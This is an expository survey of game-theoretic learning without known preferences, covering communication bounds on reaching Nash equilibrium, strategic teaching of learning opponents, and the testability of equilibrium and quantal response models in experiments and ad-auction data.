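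The first case covers regular sealed-bid auctions in which each bidder knows what an item is worth to them and sees all the bids afterwards. A bidder has to forecast the rivals' bids but doesn't need to know the reasons for them. Likewise, if a were 3 or 1/3 at random in each round, B could learn from the record how often A shows Heads. In Harsanyi's approach, B had to know the odds of each value in advance.

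When a player's payoff depends on someone else's type, seeing only actions isn't enough to ensure that play reaches equilibrium. In one of Dekel and colleagues' examples, a first player has type +1 with probability 2/3 and type −1 otherwise, and always chooses the number that matches their type. A second player sees this choice but not the type, also chooses +1 or −1, and earns the product of the type and both choices. The second player should always choose +1, but may believe that type −1 chooses +1 and that type +1 tosses a coin. Under this belief, the first player would choose +1 two thirds of the time, which matches what the second player sees. But −1 would then be the second player's better choice, so they may choose it forever.

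Dekel and colleagues use this framework to criticise some models in applied economics, which assume that players have no common prior, so they disagree about how likely the types are, but still play a Nash equilibrium, so each knows the others' strategies. Dekel and colleagues doubt that learning could produce this combination. Suppose chance picks left or right with equal probability, and a third player sees the result and copies it. Two others can each take a sure 3/4 or make a bet that pays 1 or nothing. One wins the bet if the third player goes left, the other if the third player goes right. The first bettor believes that chance picks left nine times in ten, and the second believes the same about right. Both know that the third player copies chance, so both bet, and this is a Nash equilibrium given their beliefs. But if they play repeatedly and see the third player's moves, they will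 notice that each side comes up half the time. The bet is worth only 1/2, so both will take the sure 3/4.

Observations that teach players each other's strategies usually teach them the odds too. Players who observe too little to learn the odds usually can't be sure of the strategies either, and then many outcomes besides Nash equilibria can persist. Dekel and colleagues did construct special games in which players learn the strategies without learning the odds, and they accept that some situations are better modelled without a common prior. They also accept that players might reach an equilibrium without a common prior by reasoning, but they find this a weak justification, since a game may have several equilibria and finding even one can require a lot of information and calculation.

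### How much the weaker predictions rule out

Correlated equilibrium still excludes most behaviour. For Dana and Eli, the two outcomes in which exactly one driver goes must each be at least as frequent as either of the other two. If we drew the four frequencies at random, with all possible sets equally likely, they would meet this condition one time in six. They can both go on at most a third of mornings, and their combined average payoff must lie between 4 and about 6.67. The Nash equilibria give them 5 or 6, so correlated equilibrium allows the pair to do worse than in any Nash equilibrium, or better.

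Coarse correlated equilibrium excludes less than correlated equilibrium, as Shapley's variant of rock-paper-scissors shows. Foster and Vohra used that game to show that fictitious play need not lead to correlated equilibrium. After many cycles, whenever Row switches from Top to Middle, Row has averaged about 1.28 in the rounds with Top and would have averaged about 1.44 in those rounds with Middle. This gap persists however long play continues. But Row's average over all rounds is also about 1.28, and no single action played throughout would have done better. The same is true of Column, so the frequencies approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria even though they keep cycling.

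Bernheim's four-by-four game shows how far the predictions can differ. Even when the players knew each other's payoffs, reasoning left nine combinations of strategies open. The game has only one correlated equilibrium, which is to play R2 with C2 every time. Regret rules out C4 and then R4, just as reasoning did. In each of the nine remaining combinations, the two payoffs add up to 7, except that they add up to 6 for R2 with C2. Let r be the share of rounds in which Row plays R2, c the share in which Column plays C2, and m the share in which both happen. Row could have earned 5 − 2c by always playing R2, and Column 5 − 2r by always playing C2. If neither has any regret, then

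7 − m ≥ 10 − 2c − 2r.

Since r + c can't exceed 1 + m, this is possible only if m is 1.

The coarse notion also allows the players to spend half their rounds on R2 with C2 and the other half on R4 with C4. Column then averages 1, and playing any single column in every round would not earn more. But Column earns −1 whenever it plays C4 and could earn 0 by playing C1 in those rounds. The absence of unconditional regret therefore does not rule out a strategy that no rational player would use. Players who follow Hart and Mas-Colell's original rule will instead play R2 with C2 in almost all rounds in the long run, without knowing each other's payoffs.

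## How long convergence takes and whether players would choose such rules

When critics object that Nash equilibria are hard to find, economists often reply that "the players will eventually get there", as Biggar and colleagues put it. The theorems on random search show that this can be true even when players don't know each other's preferences. But we can use equilibrium to predict how two firms or thirty commuters will behave only if they would reach it in a reasonable time and be willing to follow the rule that leads them there.

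### Actions as messages

Ten players with two actions each can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of actions, and a player may value each one differently. Each player's payoff table therefore has 1,024 entries, which only that player knows at the start. Under an uncoupled rule, the others can learn about the table only from that player's actions. A choice between two actions conveys at most one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question, so the ten players together convey at most ten bits per period. If they must exchange 1,000 bits to find an equilibrium, they need at least 100 periods under any such rule.

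Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm pointed out this connection in 2004. It let theorists draw on communication complexity, which studies how many bits people must exchange to solve a problem when each holds part of the information. The resulting minimums count only messages, so they apply even if players have unlimited computing power and memory, agree on a code in advance and ignore their own interests. They also apply to regret testing and every other uncoupled rule.

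### Exact equilibria

In *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures* (2007) and its journal version, *How Long to Equilibrium?* (2010), Hart and Mansour proved that the minimum can grow exponentially with the number of players. Their simplest construction splits the players into two teams. Each team has a private list of combinations of everyone's actions, and its members earn 2 whenever a combination on their list occurs. At any other combination, two members of the team play matching pennies against each other, so one of them would gain by switching. A pure equilibrium is therefore a combination that appears on both lists.

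The teams' problem is like that of two people who have diaries for the next 1,024 days and want to know whether they share a free day. In the worst case, they must exchange 1,024 bits, one for each day. Ten players who each send one bit per period therefore need at least 103 periods to find a pure equilibrium or establish that there is none. Each additional player doubles the number of bits required. With thirty players, the minimum is about 36 million periods, or 98,000 years if they play once a day.

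Knowing that a pure equilibrium exists helps only a little. Hart and Mansour also considered games with four actions per player in which every sequence of improving moves ends, so players who keep improving always reach equilibrium. For n players, the minimum still grows at least in proportion to 2^(n/2).

For mixed equilibria, Hart and Mansour started from a game almost identical to the matching game. As in the halving example, B needs ten bits to learn a if it is one of 1,024 values, and no finite number of bits is enough if a can be any number in an interval. They found this bound unsatisfactory because it only reflects how many digits it takes to write down a payoff.

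They therefore adapted Jordan's game so that each uncertain payoff has only two possible values. There are ten players. The second wants to differ from the first, and everyone else wants to match the player before them (for the first player, this is the tenth). The second player also gets a private bonus if the first two both choose a particular action. The other eight can play in 256 ways, and for each the bonus is either zero or a known fraction. The first player's equilibrium probability depends on the average of all 256 bonuses, and the fractions are chosen so that no two sets of bonuses have the same average. The second player therefore has to convey 256 yes-or-no answers, one per period, before the first player can be in exact equilibrium.

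Requiring exact equilibrium is a severe standard here. Those equilibrium probabilities all lie between 0.5 and about 0.502, and if all ten players tossed coins from the first day, nobody could gain more than about 0.002 by changing. Hart and Mansour acknowledged that their methods couldn't handle approximate equilibria.

### Approximate equilibria

Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016) closed this gap in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*. They proved that when payoffs lie between 0 and 1, for some fixed ε above zero, two players with N actions each may need a number of periods that grows as a power of N to reach an ε-equilibrium. With n players who have two actions each, the number grows exponentially in n, even if a small fraction of the players may do anything they like. The bounds hold for rules that randomise and don't depend on any unproved assumption.

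The result is surprising because an approximate equilibrium is easy to describe and check. As Roughgarden explains, every two-player game has an ε-equilibrium in which each player randomises evenly over a short list of actions, whose length grows only with the logarithm of N. If both players were shown the two lists, each could privately check their own part against their own payoffs, so the only difficulty is finding the lists.

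Babichenko and Rubinstein made them hard to find by hiding the equilibrium at the end of a path. Imagine a vast network of points with a path running through it. For each point, Alice holds a long string of bits and Bob holds the position of the one bit that matters, so they can learn where the path goes next only by exchanging messages. Babichenko and Rubinstein then convert the network into a continuous function f for which f(x) is close to x only where a path ends. In the game, Alice chooses a point x and does best by matching Bob's point y, while Bob does best by choosing f(x). They can both be nearly best-responding only if x and f(x) nearly coincide, that is, at the end of a path. (Other parts of the payoffs reward each player for revealing the private information that the other needs, which allows Bob's payoffs to depend only on what Bob knows.)

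Göös and Rubinstein (2018), in *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, strengthened the two-player bound from some small power of N to nearly N². Since a payoff table for two players has N² entries, the worst case requires almost as many messages as one player would need to send the whole table. They conclude that this is strong evidence that no plausible process converges to approximate equilibrium in all games.

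Both results describe how the minimum grows in large games, for some small, unspecified ε, so we can't use them to judge a game in which two players have three actions each. Players can also reach a loose enough approximation quickly. Göös and Rubinstein cite a method by which two players can find an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.382 after exchanging a number of bits that grows only as a power of log N.

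Players could avoid the communication bounds by publishing their payoffs, but they would then face a problem of computation. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, show that this problem affects even very poor approximations. With payoffs between 0 and 1, any behaviour at all is an ε-equilibrium for ε = 1. Yet for every fixed ε below 1, even 0.99, there is a fixed number of players for whom no method can find an ε-equilibrium in time that grows only as a power of the size of the payoff table. This result does rest on an unproved assumption, that finding the end of a hidden path takes exponential time. (Deng and colleagues note that recent preprints by OpenAI and by Anthropic's model Claude report faster methods for a related problem, but that the speed-ups are too small to contradict this assumption directly.)

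### Equilibria that players can reach quickly

In two-player zero-sum games, time is much less of a problem. Roughgarden explains that if both players use a nearly maximising version of fictitious play, their average strategies form an ε-equilibrium after a number of periods proportional to (log N)/ε², where N is the number of actions. For a given ε, squaring the number of actions therefore only doubles the time.

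Correlated equilibrium is also much faster to reach. Hart and Mansour give a procedure in which every player privately runs the same algorithm. The algorithm proposes a mixed strategy for each player, the players announce the payoffs they would expect from it, and the algorithm uses these announcements to choose the next proposal. The number of bits exchanged grows only polynomially with the number of players and the length of the payoffs, while the payoff tables double in size with each new player. So the size of the tables alone can't explain why Nash equilibrium takes so long.

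For two players, *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (2023) and *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (2023) sharpened the contrast with methods in which each player keeps their own regret low. The players reach an approximate correlated equilibrium after exchanging a number of bits that grows as a power of log N, where the power is proportional to 1/ε. Reaching an approximate Nash equilibrium takes almost N² bits in the worst case. But the new methods are faster only in very large games. If ε is 0.1 and the power is 10, the guaranteed upper limit for a game with 1,000 actions is about 10 billion bits, whereas one payoff table has only a million entries.

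### Whether real games are like the worst case

The bounds are for the hardest game in a family, such as one with an equilibrium hidden at the end of a path. Nobody has ever had to play such a game, and everyday games usually have structure that makes them easier. For example, if ten drivers each choose between two roads, and each cares only about which road they take and how many of the others take it, each driver's payoff table has 20 different entries instead of 1,024. The drivers could tell each other all their payoffs in a short time.

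Some evidence suggests that simple rules reach equilibrium in most games. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2023) calls a game connected if players can get from any combination of actions that isn't a pure equilibrium to every pure equilibrium through a series of best responses. It proves that nearly all games with a pure equilibrium and no ties between payoffs are connected when there are many players relative to the number of actions. In connected games, some simple uncoupled rules are certain to reach a pure equilibrium. However, *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (2026) shows that if the number of players stays fixed while the number of actions grows, a positive fraction of these games remains unconnected.

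This answers the objection about time less well than the objection that simple rules fail in some games, because players who are certain to reach equilibrium may still take very long. It also leaves out games without a pure equilibrium. Hart and Mansour studied games in which a coin toss decides each player's best response to each combination of the others' actions. The expected number of bits still grows like 2ⁿ, mainly because a fixed share of such games has no pure equilibrium and the players can't easily be sure of that. In those games, players who follow a simple rule would keep changing their actions without ever learning that no pure equilibrium exists.

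Exact equilibrium can also be slow to reach in games with special structure. In potential games, improving moves always lead to equilibrium, but *Communication complexity of Nash equilibrium in potential games* (2020) proves that the minimum communication needed to find one still grows as a power of N for two players with N actions each, and exponentially in the square root of the number of players when each has two actions. This holds only for exact equilibrium or for errors that shrink as the games grow. Suppose all the players have the same payoffs, between 0 and 1, and they move one at a time and only for a gain of at least 0.01. Each move raises the shared payoff by at least 0.01, so they must stop within 100 moves, when no player can gain as much as 0.01 by moving alone.

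Time is therefore a serious objection to predicting Nash equilibrium in large games with complicated interactions, where convergence may take so long that it never happens in practice. The objection is weak for small games and for large games with a simple structure. But the fact that players could converge quickly doesn't show that they will. In the matching game, B needs only a few bits to learn the value of *a* accurately enough for practical purposes, yet the guaranteed convergence of regret testing is extremely slow. Roughgarden makes a similar point about computation, since people rarely choose their actions by solving linear programs, however quickly those can be solved.

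### Teaching an opponent who learns

All these results concern what happens if the players follow a rule. In *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, the economist Burkhard Schipper asks whether they would want to. In his example, Rowena and Colin each run a firm and choose how much to produce. Rowena's profit is listed first.

| | Colin makes 2.7 units | Colin makes 3.6 units |
|---|---|---|
| Rowena makes 3.6 units | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
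| Rowena makes 5.4 units | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

Rowena earns more from 3.6 units whatever Colin does. Colin's best response is 3.6 units too, so in the only equilibrium each earns 13.

Suppose that in a second game, making 5.4 units earns Rowena 17 and 14 instead of 15 and 9, while Colin's profits are the same as before. Rowena would always make 5.4 units, Colin's best response would be 2.7, and that would be the only equilibrium. If Colin follows an uncoupled rule that reaches equilibrium in every game, the rule must bring him to 2.7 units when Rowena plays as she would in the second game, because it responds only to her actions and his own payoffs. So in the original game Rowena can act as if she had the second game's payoffs. Colin then settles on 2.7 units and earns 7, while she earns 15 instead of 13.

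This can happen without either firm making a mistake. Colin learns correctly from what he sees, and Rowena gains by leading him to a false conclusion. A did the same in the matching game by imitating a player with a = 1.

Schipper generalises the example by treating the choice of a rule as a game. Each player picks one rule for all two-player games with a given number of actions, and the payoff is the player's long-run average payoff in each game, averaged over all those games. He proves that no rule can be uncoupled, reach equilibrium in every game, and be a best response to itself. Against an opponent whose rule has the first two properties, a player can on average earn at least as much as a leader who publicly commits to an action and lets the other respond, which is more than the player would earn by using the same rule as the opponent. To do this, the player only has to act like someone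 for whom the leader's action is always best.

Rowena can't tell at first which action to commit to if she doesn't know Colin's payoffs. But her ignorance doesn't protect Colin if his rule uses only a fixed number of recent periods and ignores the date. Rowena can make 3.6 units until he settles, then 5.4 until he settles again, to see how he responds to each. She can then commit to whichever earns her more. She needs a longer memory than Colin but no information that he lacks.

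The result still holds if we consider only games where each player has two actions, only potential games, or only games with a single equilibrium. Aiming for correlated equilibrium doesn't help, because the only correlated equilibrium in each of the two games above is its Nash equilibrium. Regret matchers are therefore as open to teaching as players who search for Nash equilibrium.

### How much teaching costs

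Schipper's theorem concerns players who care only about long-run averages, or who are patient enough. Impatience can make teaching unprofitable, especially when the other player learns slowly. While Colin still makes 3.6 units, Rowena earns 9 by making 5.4 units, 4 less than she earns in equilibrium. Only after he switches does she earn more than in equilibrium, by 2 per period. If he takes ten periods to switch, teaching is profitable only if her discount factor is above about 0.96, and if he takes 100, it must be above 0.996. So slow learning weakens the motive to teach, as well as the prediction that players will reach equilibrium in time.

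Teaching also fails if both players try it. In the market Schipper took these numbers from, if both firms made 5.4 units, the price would only just cover their costs. His theorem shows that mutual learning isn't stable, but it doesn't predict what two players will do if they both understand this.

In some games, nobody gains by teaching. If each player has an action that is best whatever the other does, neither has anything to teach the other. The same is true if one outcome is best for both, as when two friends want to meet at the better of two cafés. Schipper calls such games "strategically trivial", because players who know they are in one can work out an equilibrium action from their own payoffs. He shows that for games that players can solve by deleting weakly dominated actions once, the positive result no longer holds if the rule must also work in a non-negligible set of other games.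 Hidden preferences also cause the least trouble in these games.

### What this means for learning as a justification

Schipper's argument shows that if we use learning to avoid explaining why players would choose equilibrium strategies, as some theorists hoped to do, we must instead explain why they would choose the learning rule. If we assume that players follow a convergent uncoupled rule even though they could do better by departing from it, we assume that they respond well to incentives within the stage game but ignore them in the repeated game. People may well behave like that, out of habit or because the stakes are small, but this is an empirical claim that doesn't follow from the theorems.

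A rule for choosing rules doesn't solve the problem either. If players used a convergent uncoupled rule to choose their rules, they couldn't converge on that same rule, because using it isn't an equilibrium of the game of choosing rules. Players also have to choose rules that converge when used together. According to Schipper, Tomasz Sadzik showed in 2011 that finding such a pair of uncoupled rules requires a great deal of coordination beforehand.

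Kalai and Lehrer's players don't have this problem, because their plans for the whole repeated game already include any teaching. But if they are patient, they need not end up in the stage-game equilibrium. Their beliefs must also contain a grain of truth. Schipper remarks that this condition indirectly brings in some information about the opponent's payoffs, because the strategies a player must consider possible are ones that are rational for the opponent.

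Simple learning is easiest to justify in large anonymous populations. If Rowena meets a different Colin every day and none of them hears about the others' experiences, nothing she teaches today's Colin will benefit her later. She might as well respond to how the Colins usually behave, as in Nash's mass-action account. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine use this argument to justify ignoring teaching when the population is large compared with players' patience. But a large population isn't always enough. Glenn Ellison constructed a three-action game in which one patient player can change the behaviour of a whole population, because those who meet that player change what they do and so influence the people they meet next. In his example, teaching can even become more effective as the population grows.

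## Whether equilibrium can be tested when preferences must be guessed

Nash's mass-action account gives a reason to expect equilibrium in large populations, but only observation can establish whether people reach it. Economists usually can't see people's payoffs, so they have to guess what the players wanted before they can report a violation of equilibrium. When they report a good fit, they may have chosen the guess that produced it.

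### What a refused offer refutes

In Weibull's two-offer protocol, the responder may refuse a tenth of the sum but not half of it. Early experimenters assumed that both people care only about their own money. The responder would then take the tenth, and a proposer who knew this would offer it. This is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium whose strategies remain in equilibrium from every later point in the game, including points that play never reaches. In laboratories, however, many proposers offer a large share and many responders refuse small ones. Experimenters concluded that people violate equilibrium, but Weibull points out that the prediction combines five hypotheses:

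1. The responder prefers a tenth to nothing.
2. The responder acts on this preference.
3. The proposer knows both of these facts, or is nearly sure of them.
4. The proposer prefers nine tenths of the sum to half of it.
5. The proposer acts on this preference and this knowledge.

The experiments show that at least one of the five is false. Suppose the proposer ranks an accepted tenth first, an even split second and a refusal last, while the responder ranks an even split first, a refusal second and an accepted tenth last. A proposer who knows this offers half, because the responder would refuse a tenth. The even split is then the only subgame-perfect outcome, so the result that seemed to violate the theory is evidence for it. If the proposer likes the even split best, it is the outcome whatever the responder prefers.

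The subgame-perfect outcome is an even split in 18 of the 36 games that fit the protocol, an accepted offer of a tenth in nine, and a refused offer of a tenth in nine. Some of these games are far-fetched, since a refused offer requires a proposer who would rather both people get nothing than share equally, but we can exclude them only by assuming something about people's tastes.

The even split is also compatible with Nash equilibrium when both people care only about money. A responder who plans to refuse anything less than half loses nothing if no such offer is made, and a proposer who expects that refusal does best to offer half. Given such preferences, only an actual refusal of money is inconsistent with Nash equilibrium.

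Knowing both players' preferences would not be enough to test for equilibrium, because the proposer may not know the responder's. A proposer who wrongly expects the responder to care only about money offers a tenth and is refused, although both have acted rationally. Weibull therefore wants experimenters to find out the subjects' preferences, as some have since done, and to tell the players what they are. Subjects who expect to play each other afterwards may have a reason to misreport their preferences. One of his remedies has each subject play against computer copies of the others, so that nobody's report affects the opponent they face.

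There may be no game to discover, because a protocol may have no stable payoffs. Weibull imagines two siblings, the younger of whom wants to have the same preferences as the older, while the older wants to have different ones. Whatever rankings of the outcomes they adopt, one of them will want to change theirs.

Weibull expected equilibrium to fail some careful tests. In one newspaper contest, readers chose a number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to two thirds of the average won a prize. If everyone just wants to win, the only equilibrium is for all to choose zero. Some readers worked this out but still chose a higher number because they correctly expected others to do so. It seems safe to guess that readers of this contest wanted to win, though a few wanted a relative to win. Weibull predicted that most people would play the equilibrium of the two-offer game once they knew each other's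 preferences, but that violations would be fairly common in slightly more complex games.

### Whether anything could count as a violation

Game theory might seem impossible to refute if analysts may revise players' assumed preferences after every surprise. In a 2005 article on this question, the philosopher Daniel Hausman stressed that applying game theory to people requires a further claim about how the results of a protocol determine their preferences, and that experiments bear largely on that claim.

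Another philosopher, Francesco Guala, replied to the charge of untestability in *Has Game Theory Been Refuted?* (2006). He argued that game theory is neither pure mathematics nor flexible enough to absorb every result, and that experiments had refuted it. Refusing a tenth does not by itself refute the theory, since payoffs can include a dislike of unequal shares. But experiments also found that refusals depend on what else the proposer could have offered. This is a problem because the standard way of deriving payoffs assumes that a person can rank every assignment of outcomes to circumstances. If one outcome is "a tenth from someone who could have offered half", some assignments place it in circumstances where nobody could have offered half, which is incoherent.

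Weibull avoids this by attaching payoffs to complete ways of playing a particular protocol, so an offer of a tenth can have a different payoff when the alternative was half than when it was nothing. This lets equilibrium accommodate the findings, but it makes the theory less useful, because watching someone choose between ten dollars and nothing no longer shows what they would do after a stingy offer. The theory's usefulness therefore depends largely on how far preferences carry over from one situation to another.

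### Payoffs that fit almost anything

Suppose an observer of the matching game knows neither player's payoffs and sees A show Heads 70 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent. These frequencies are an equilibrium if a is 4 and B gets 3/7 instead of 1 for showing Tails against A's Heads. Any other frequencies are also an equilibrium for some pair of payoffs, as long as both players sometimes show each side. But players choose independently in an equilibrium of the stage game, so with frequencies of 70 and 20 per cent, both would have to show Heads in 14 per cent of rounds. The observer could therefore still reject equilibrium in the stage game if the two coins were correlated.

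Ledyard (1986) found in *The scope of the hypothesis of Bayesian equilibrium* that almost any behaviour could be a Bayesian equilibrium of some game. In any Bayesian game with positive prior probabilities, changing the payoff numbers without changing any player's ranking of the outcomes can make any combination of undominated strategies an equilibrium.

An auction shows how much freedom this gives. Suppose a painting is worth 100 to a bidder whose rival is equally likely to bid 20 or 50, and the winner pays their own bid. Bidding 21 gains 79 half the time, while bidding 51 always gains 49. If the bidder's payoff is proportional to the gain, 51 is better. If it grows with the square of the gain, 21 is better, because half of 79² is about 3,120 and 49² is 2,401. Both kinds of bidder prefer more money to less, so they rank the outcomes the same way. But no payoff that rises with the gain can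 justify a bid of 35, which wins only when 21 would and costs 14 more.

The bid of 21 cannot be shown to be a mistake when the analyst can choose the bidder's attitude to risk after seeing the bid. An analyst who fixes that attitude in advance, for example by watching the same person choose among lotteries, can find the bid mistaken. Zambrano (2004), in *Testable implications of subjective expected utility theory*, showed that for individual decisions, too, how much expected-payoff maximisation predicts depends critically on what the analyst knows about the person's decision problem.

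Weibull's outline of a better test also requires the experimenter either to measure preferences or to restrict them in advance. Randomly matched subjects, whose tastes may differ, play until the frequencies of their choices settle. The experimenter then tells them the frequencies and has them choose once more. Equilibrium passes if enough of these choices are best responses to beliefs that agree with the frequencies. An experimenter who has not measured the subjects' preferences must choose a class of possible payoff functions beforehand, and equilibrium can fail the test only if that class is narrow enough to rule out some behaviour.

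### Random errors instead of unusual tastes

Many experimenters keep the assumption that payoffs equal money and explain departures from equilibrium as errors. In a quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, a random error with an average of zero affects the payoff of each action. Players choose whatever looks best after the errors, and they correctly anticipate how often the others will choose each action. In the most common version, a player chooses action j with probability

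e^(λuⱼ) / Σ e^(λuₖ),

where uⱼ is the expected payoff of action j and the sum runs over all the player's actions k. When λ is 0, choices are purely random, and as λ grows they approach a Nash equilibrium. The smoothed responses of the nearly maximising players in the matching game follow this formula with λ = 20.

Analysts who use quantal response equilibrium choose the λ that fits the data best, and often get a far better fit than Nash equilibrium gives. In 2004, Colin Camerer and colleagues proposed that it replace Nash equilibrium as the standard benchmark. But Haile, Hortacsu and Kosenok (2008) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that if analysts may also choose the distribution of the errors, quantal response equilibrium can fit any frequencies of play in any finite game, provided every action occurs sometimes.

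Suppose Rosa and Tom, the two shopkeepers, set prices only once. Cutting prices would earn Rosa 1 more than keeping them high, whatever Tom does, but she keeps them high 80 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the error added to her payoff from keeping prices high is +1.5 with probability 0.8 and −6 with probability 0.2, which averages zero, and that the error for cutting them is negligible. Keeping prices high then looks better to Rosa exactly 80 per cent of the time, so her behaviour fits a quantal response equilibrium even though she usually takes the worse action. Haile and colleagues show that suitable errors exist even if analysts must make the errors on different actions independent, or must give them all the same distribution. So if the payoffs are unknown, analysts can learn nothing about them from how often players choose each action in a single game.

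Requiring both independence and identical distributions, as the common formula does, restores some testable content, because better actions must then be more frequent. This rules out Rosa's behaviour. In *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) built such conditions into the definition in response to an early draft of the criticism. In their version, a player chooses better actions more often, and an action becomes more frequent if its expected payoff rises while those of the other actions stay the same.

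Haile and colleagues think that comparing different games is the most promising test. If the errors keep the same distribution when the payoffs change, Rosa can't keep prices high more often when she gains 2 instead of 1 from cutting them. With the errors above, she would always cut them. Another test is to remove an option and check that the player chooses none of the others less often. This works in games where the other players' behaviour doesn't change, such as when the player moves first and the rival responds to the move. For a player with three options, four such treatments give nine inequalities that the data could violate.

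These tests assume that the distribution of errors stays the same across games, which may be false if, for example, people make larger errors when the stakes are larger. Haile and colleagues report that one study formally rejected a fixed error distribution and that another found it predicted poorly across games. Most studies had estimated a new λ for each version of a game, so they didn't test this assumption. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum, 2019) later introduced a statistical test that doesn't require analysts to choose a particular form for the error distribution.

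### Working backwards from play to preferences

Economists who study firms often assume equilibrium and use it to infer preferences. In the matching game, for instance, they could infer a from how often B shows Heads. Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer (2008) asked in *The Identification Power of Equilibrium in Simple Games* how much such inferences depend on the equilibrium assumption. They replaced it with successive rounds of the reasoning behind rationalizability, the first of which requires only that players respond optimally to some belief.

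Suppose two people bid for a painting. Each privately values it at some amount between 0 and 100, with all amounts equally likely, and the winner pays their own bid. In equilibrium, each bids half their value, so a bid of 40 implies a value of exactly 80. If the analyst assumes only that bidders are rational and think any positive bid might win, a bid of 40 implies only that the value is at least 40.

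Another round of reasoning helps a little. A bidder with value v who knows that the rival never bids above their own value can expect to gain at least v²/400 by bidding v/2. A bid can gain at most v minus the bid, so a rational bidder never bids above v − v²/400. A bid of 40 therefore implies a value of at least about 45. Further rounds can raise this lower limit, but bidding below the equilibrium amount always remains rationalizable, so no round excludes a value of 100. Here, the equilibrium assumption narrows the range of possible values from 45–100 to a single number. Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer doubt that economists would want to drop the assumption in such auctions, because they might then learn too little about the bidders' values.

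They also consider two firms deciding whether to enter a market. Each earns t if it enters alone, h less if the other enters too, and nothing if it stays out. The analyst sees which firms entered in many towns, but not their profits. In a simulation where h was 0.5 for both firms, assuming equilibrium in pure strategies confined the estimates to a small region around the true values. Assuming only one round of rationality gave a lower limit on the harm from competition but no upper one, because both firms might enter a town expecting to be alone, however much competition would hurt them.

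If the firms know each other's payoffs, however, two rounds of reasoning allow exactly the same outcomes as equilibrium when mixed equilibria are included. In that game, assuming equilibrium adds little to assuming that firms know each other's payoffs, which is the most doubtful assumption when preferences are private.

A wrong equilibrium assumption can make an analyst confident in a false conclusion. Suppose t varies between firms and towns along a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and h is 1. Each firm knows only its own t and thinks there is an even chance that the other will enter. It therefore enters when t is at least 0.5, which happens in 31 per cent of towns, independently of what the other firm does. An analyst who assumes that the firms know each other's payoffs and play a pure equilibrium will find that an average t of −0.5 and an h of 0 fit the data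 perfectly, and will wrongly conclude that competition does no harm. Assuming only that the firms are rational gives a wide range of estimates, but the range includes the true values.

### Values inferred from low regret

Online advertisers adjust their bids constantly, so it is especially doubtful that they reach equilibrium. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, assumed only that each advertiser has low regret, meaning that keeping one fixed bid for the whole period would not have earned it much more than its actual bids did. They applied this assumption to auctions for places beside search results, where the price of each click is the lowest bid that would have kept the advertiser's place. The analyst sees the bids and can calculate how many clicks other bids would have brought and at what cost, but does not know how much a click is worth to the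 advertiser.

Suppose an advertiser got 100 clicks for $80. A higher bid would have brought 120 clicks for $120, so the extra clicks would have cost $2 each. A lower bid would have brought 70 clicks for $44, saving $1.20 for each click lost. If the advertiser has no regret, it must value a click at between $1.20 and $2. If the higher bid had cost only $100 instead, the extra clicks would have cost $1 each, and the advertiser would have some regret whatever value it placed on a click. Its regret would be smallest at a value of $1.12 per click, where it earned 7 per cent less than it would have with the best of these fixed bids.

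Nekipelov and colleagues studied a week of bidding by nine accounts from one industry on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. They chose advertisers who changed their bids often and probably used software to do so. On average, advertisers bid about 60 per cent of the inferred value of a click. For almost 30 per cent of the listings in an account, the bids were consistent with some value per click at practically no regret, as equilibrium would require if bids were stable. For the others, the smallest possible error was spread fairly evenly up to 40 per cent. Nekipelov and colleagues interpret these as listings where the advertiser was still learning, whereas an analyst who assumed equilibrium would have treated the bids as best responses. Dropping the equilibrium assumption also sacrificed little precision, since the estimates improve with more data almost as fast as equilibrium-based ones.

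The values inferred from the Bing data can't be checked, because only the advertisers know the true ones. The method assumes that a click's value stays constant all week, and bids on a few listings appeared to exceed that value, perhaps because it had changed. A large error could mean that the advertiser was learning slowly, but it could also mean that the advertiser was pursuing something other than profit from clicks. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) tried the method on people bidding in an experimental ad auction, estimating each bidder's value as the whole number from 1 to 60 that gave the least regret. The estimates were at least as accurate as those that assumed equilibrium, but bidders with low values tended to bid too much, which leads the method to overestimate their values.

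## What people do in experiments when they know or do not know each other's preferences

Weibull wanted experimenters to measure their subjects' preferences and then tell the subjects each other's. Economists can do both roughly in a laboratory. By comparing people who know each other's preferences with people who don't, they can estimate how much equilibrium play depends on that knowledge.

### How well people guess what others want

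*Epistemic Conditions for the Failure of Nash Equilibrium* (Healy, 2013) considers three reasons why people might not play an equilibrium. They may care about more than their own money, they may hold wrong beliefs about the other players, or they may fail to do what they themselves judge best. Healy had subjects play two-player games for money, with two strategies per player, and state what they thought the opponent would do and how the opponent would rank the four possible outcomes.

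Brunner, Kauffeldt and Rau (2017), in *Does mutual knowledge of preferences lead to more equilibrium play?*, report the main result from a 2011 version of Healy's study. Both players correctly predicted how their opponent ranked the outcomes in only 64 per cent of the games. If their guesses were independent, each was right about 80 per cent of the time, so people have some idea of each other's tastes. But in more than a third of the games, at least one player was wrong about the other's ranking, and so about which game they were playing. Healy attributed the failure of equilibrium largely to "the failure of subjects to agree on the game they are playing".

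Even 64 per cent overstates how often players know enough about each other's preferences, because they can know how the other player ranks the outcomes without knowing that player's payoffs. In the matching game, A ranks the outcomes in the same order whenever a is above 1, but B's equilibrium probability of Heads depends on the exact value of a.

Healy's result doesn't show how much wrong guesses about preferences kept subjects from reaching equilibrium. Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions for two players also include mutual knowledge of rationality and of conjectures, and these failed too. Very few games met all the conditions, so subjects might have missed the equilibrium even if they had known each other's preferences.

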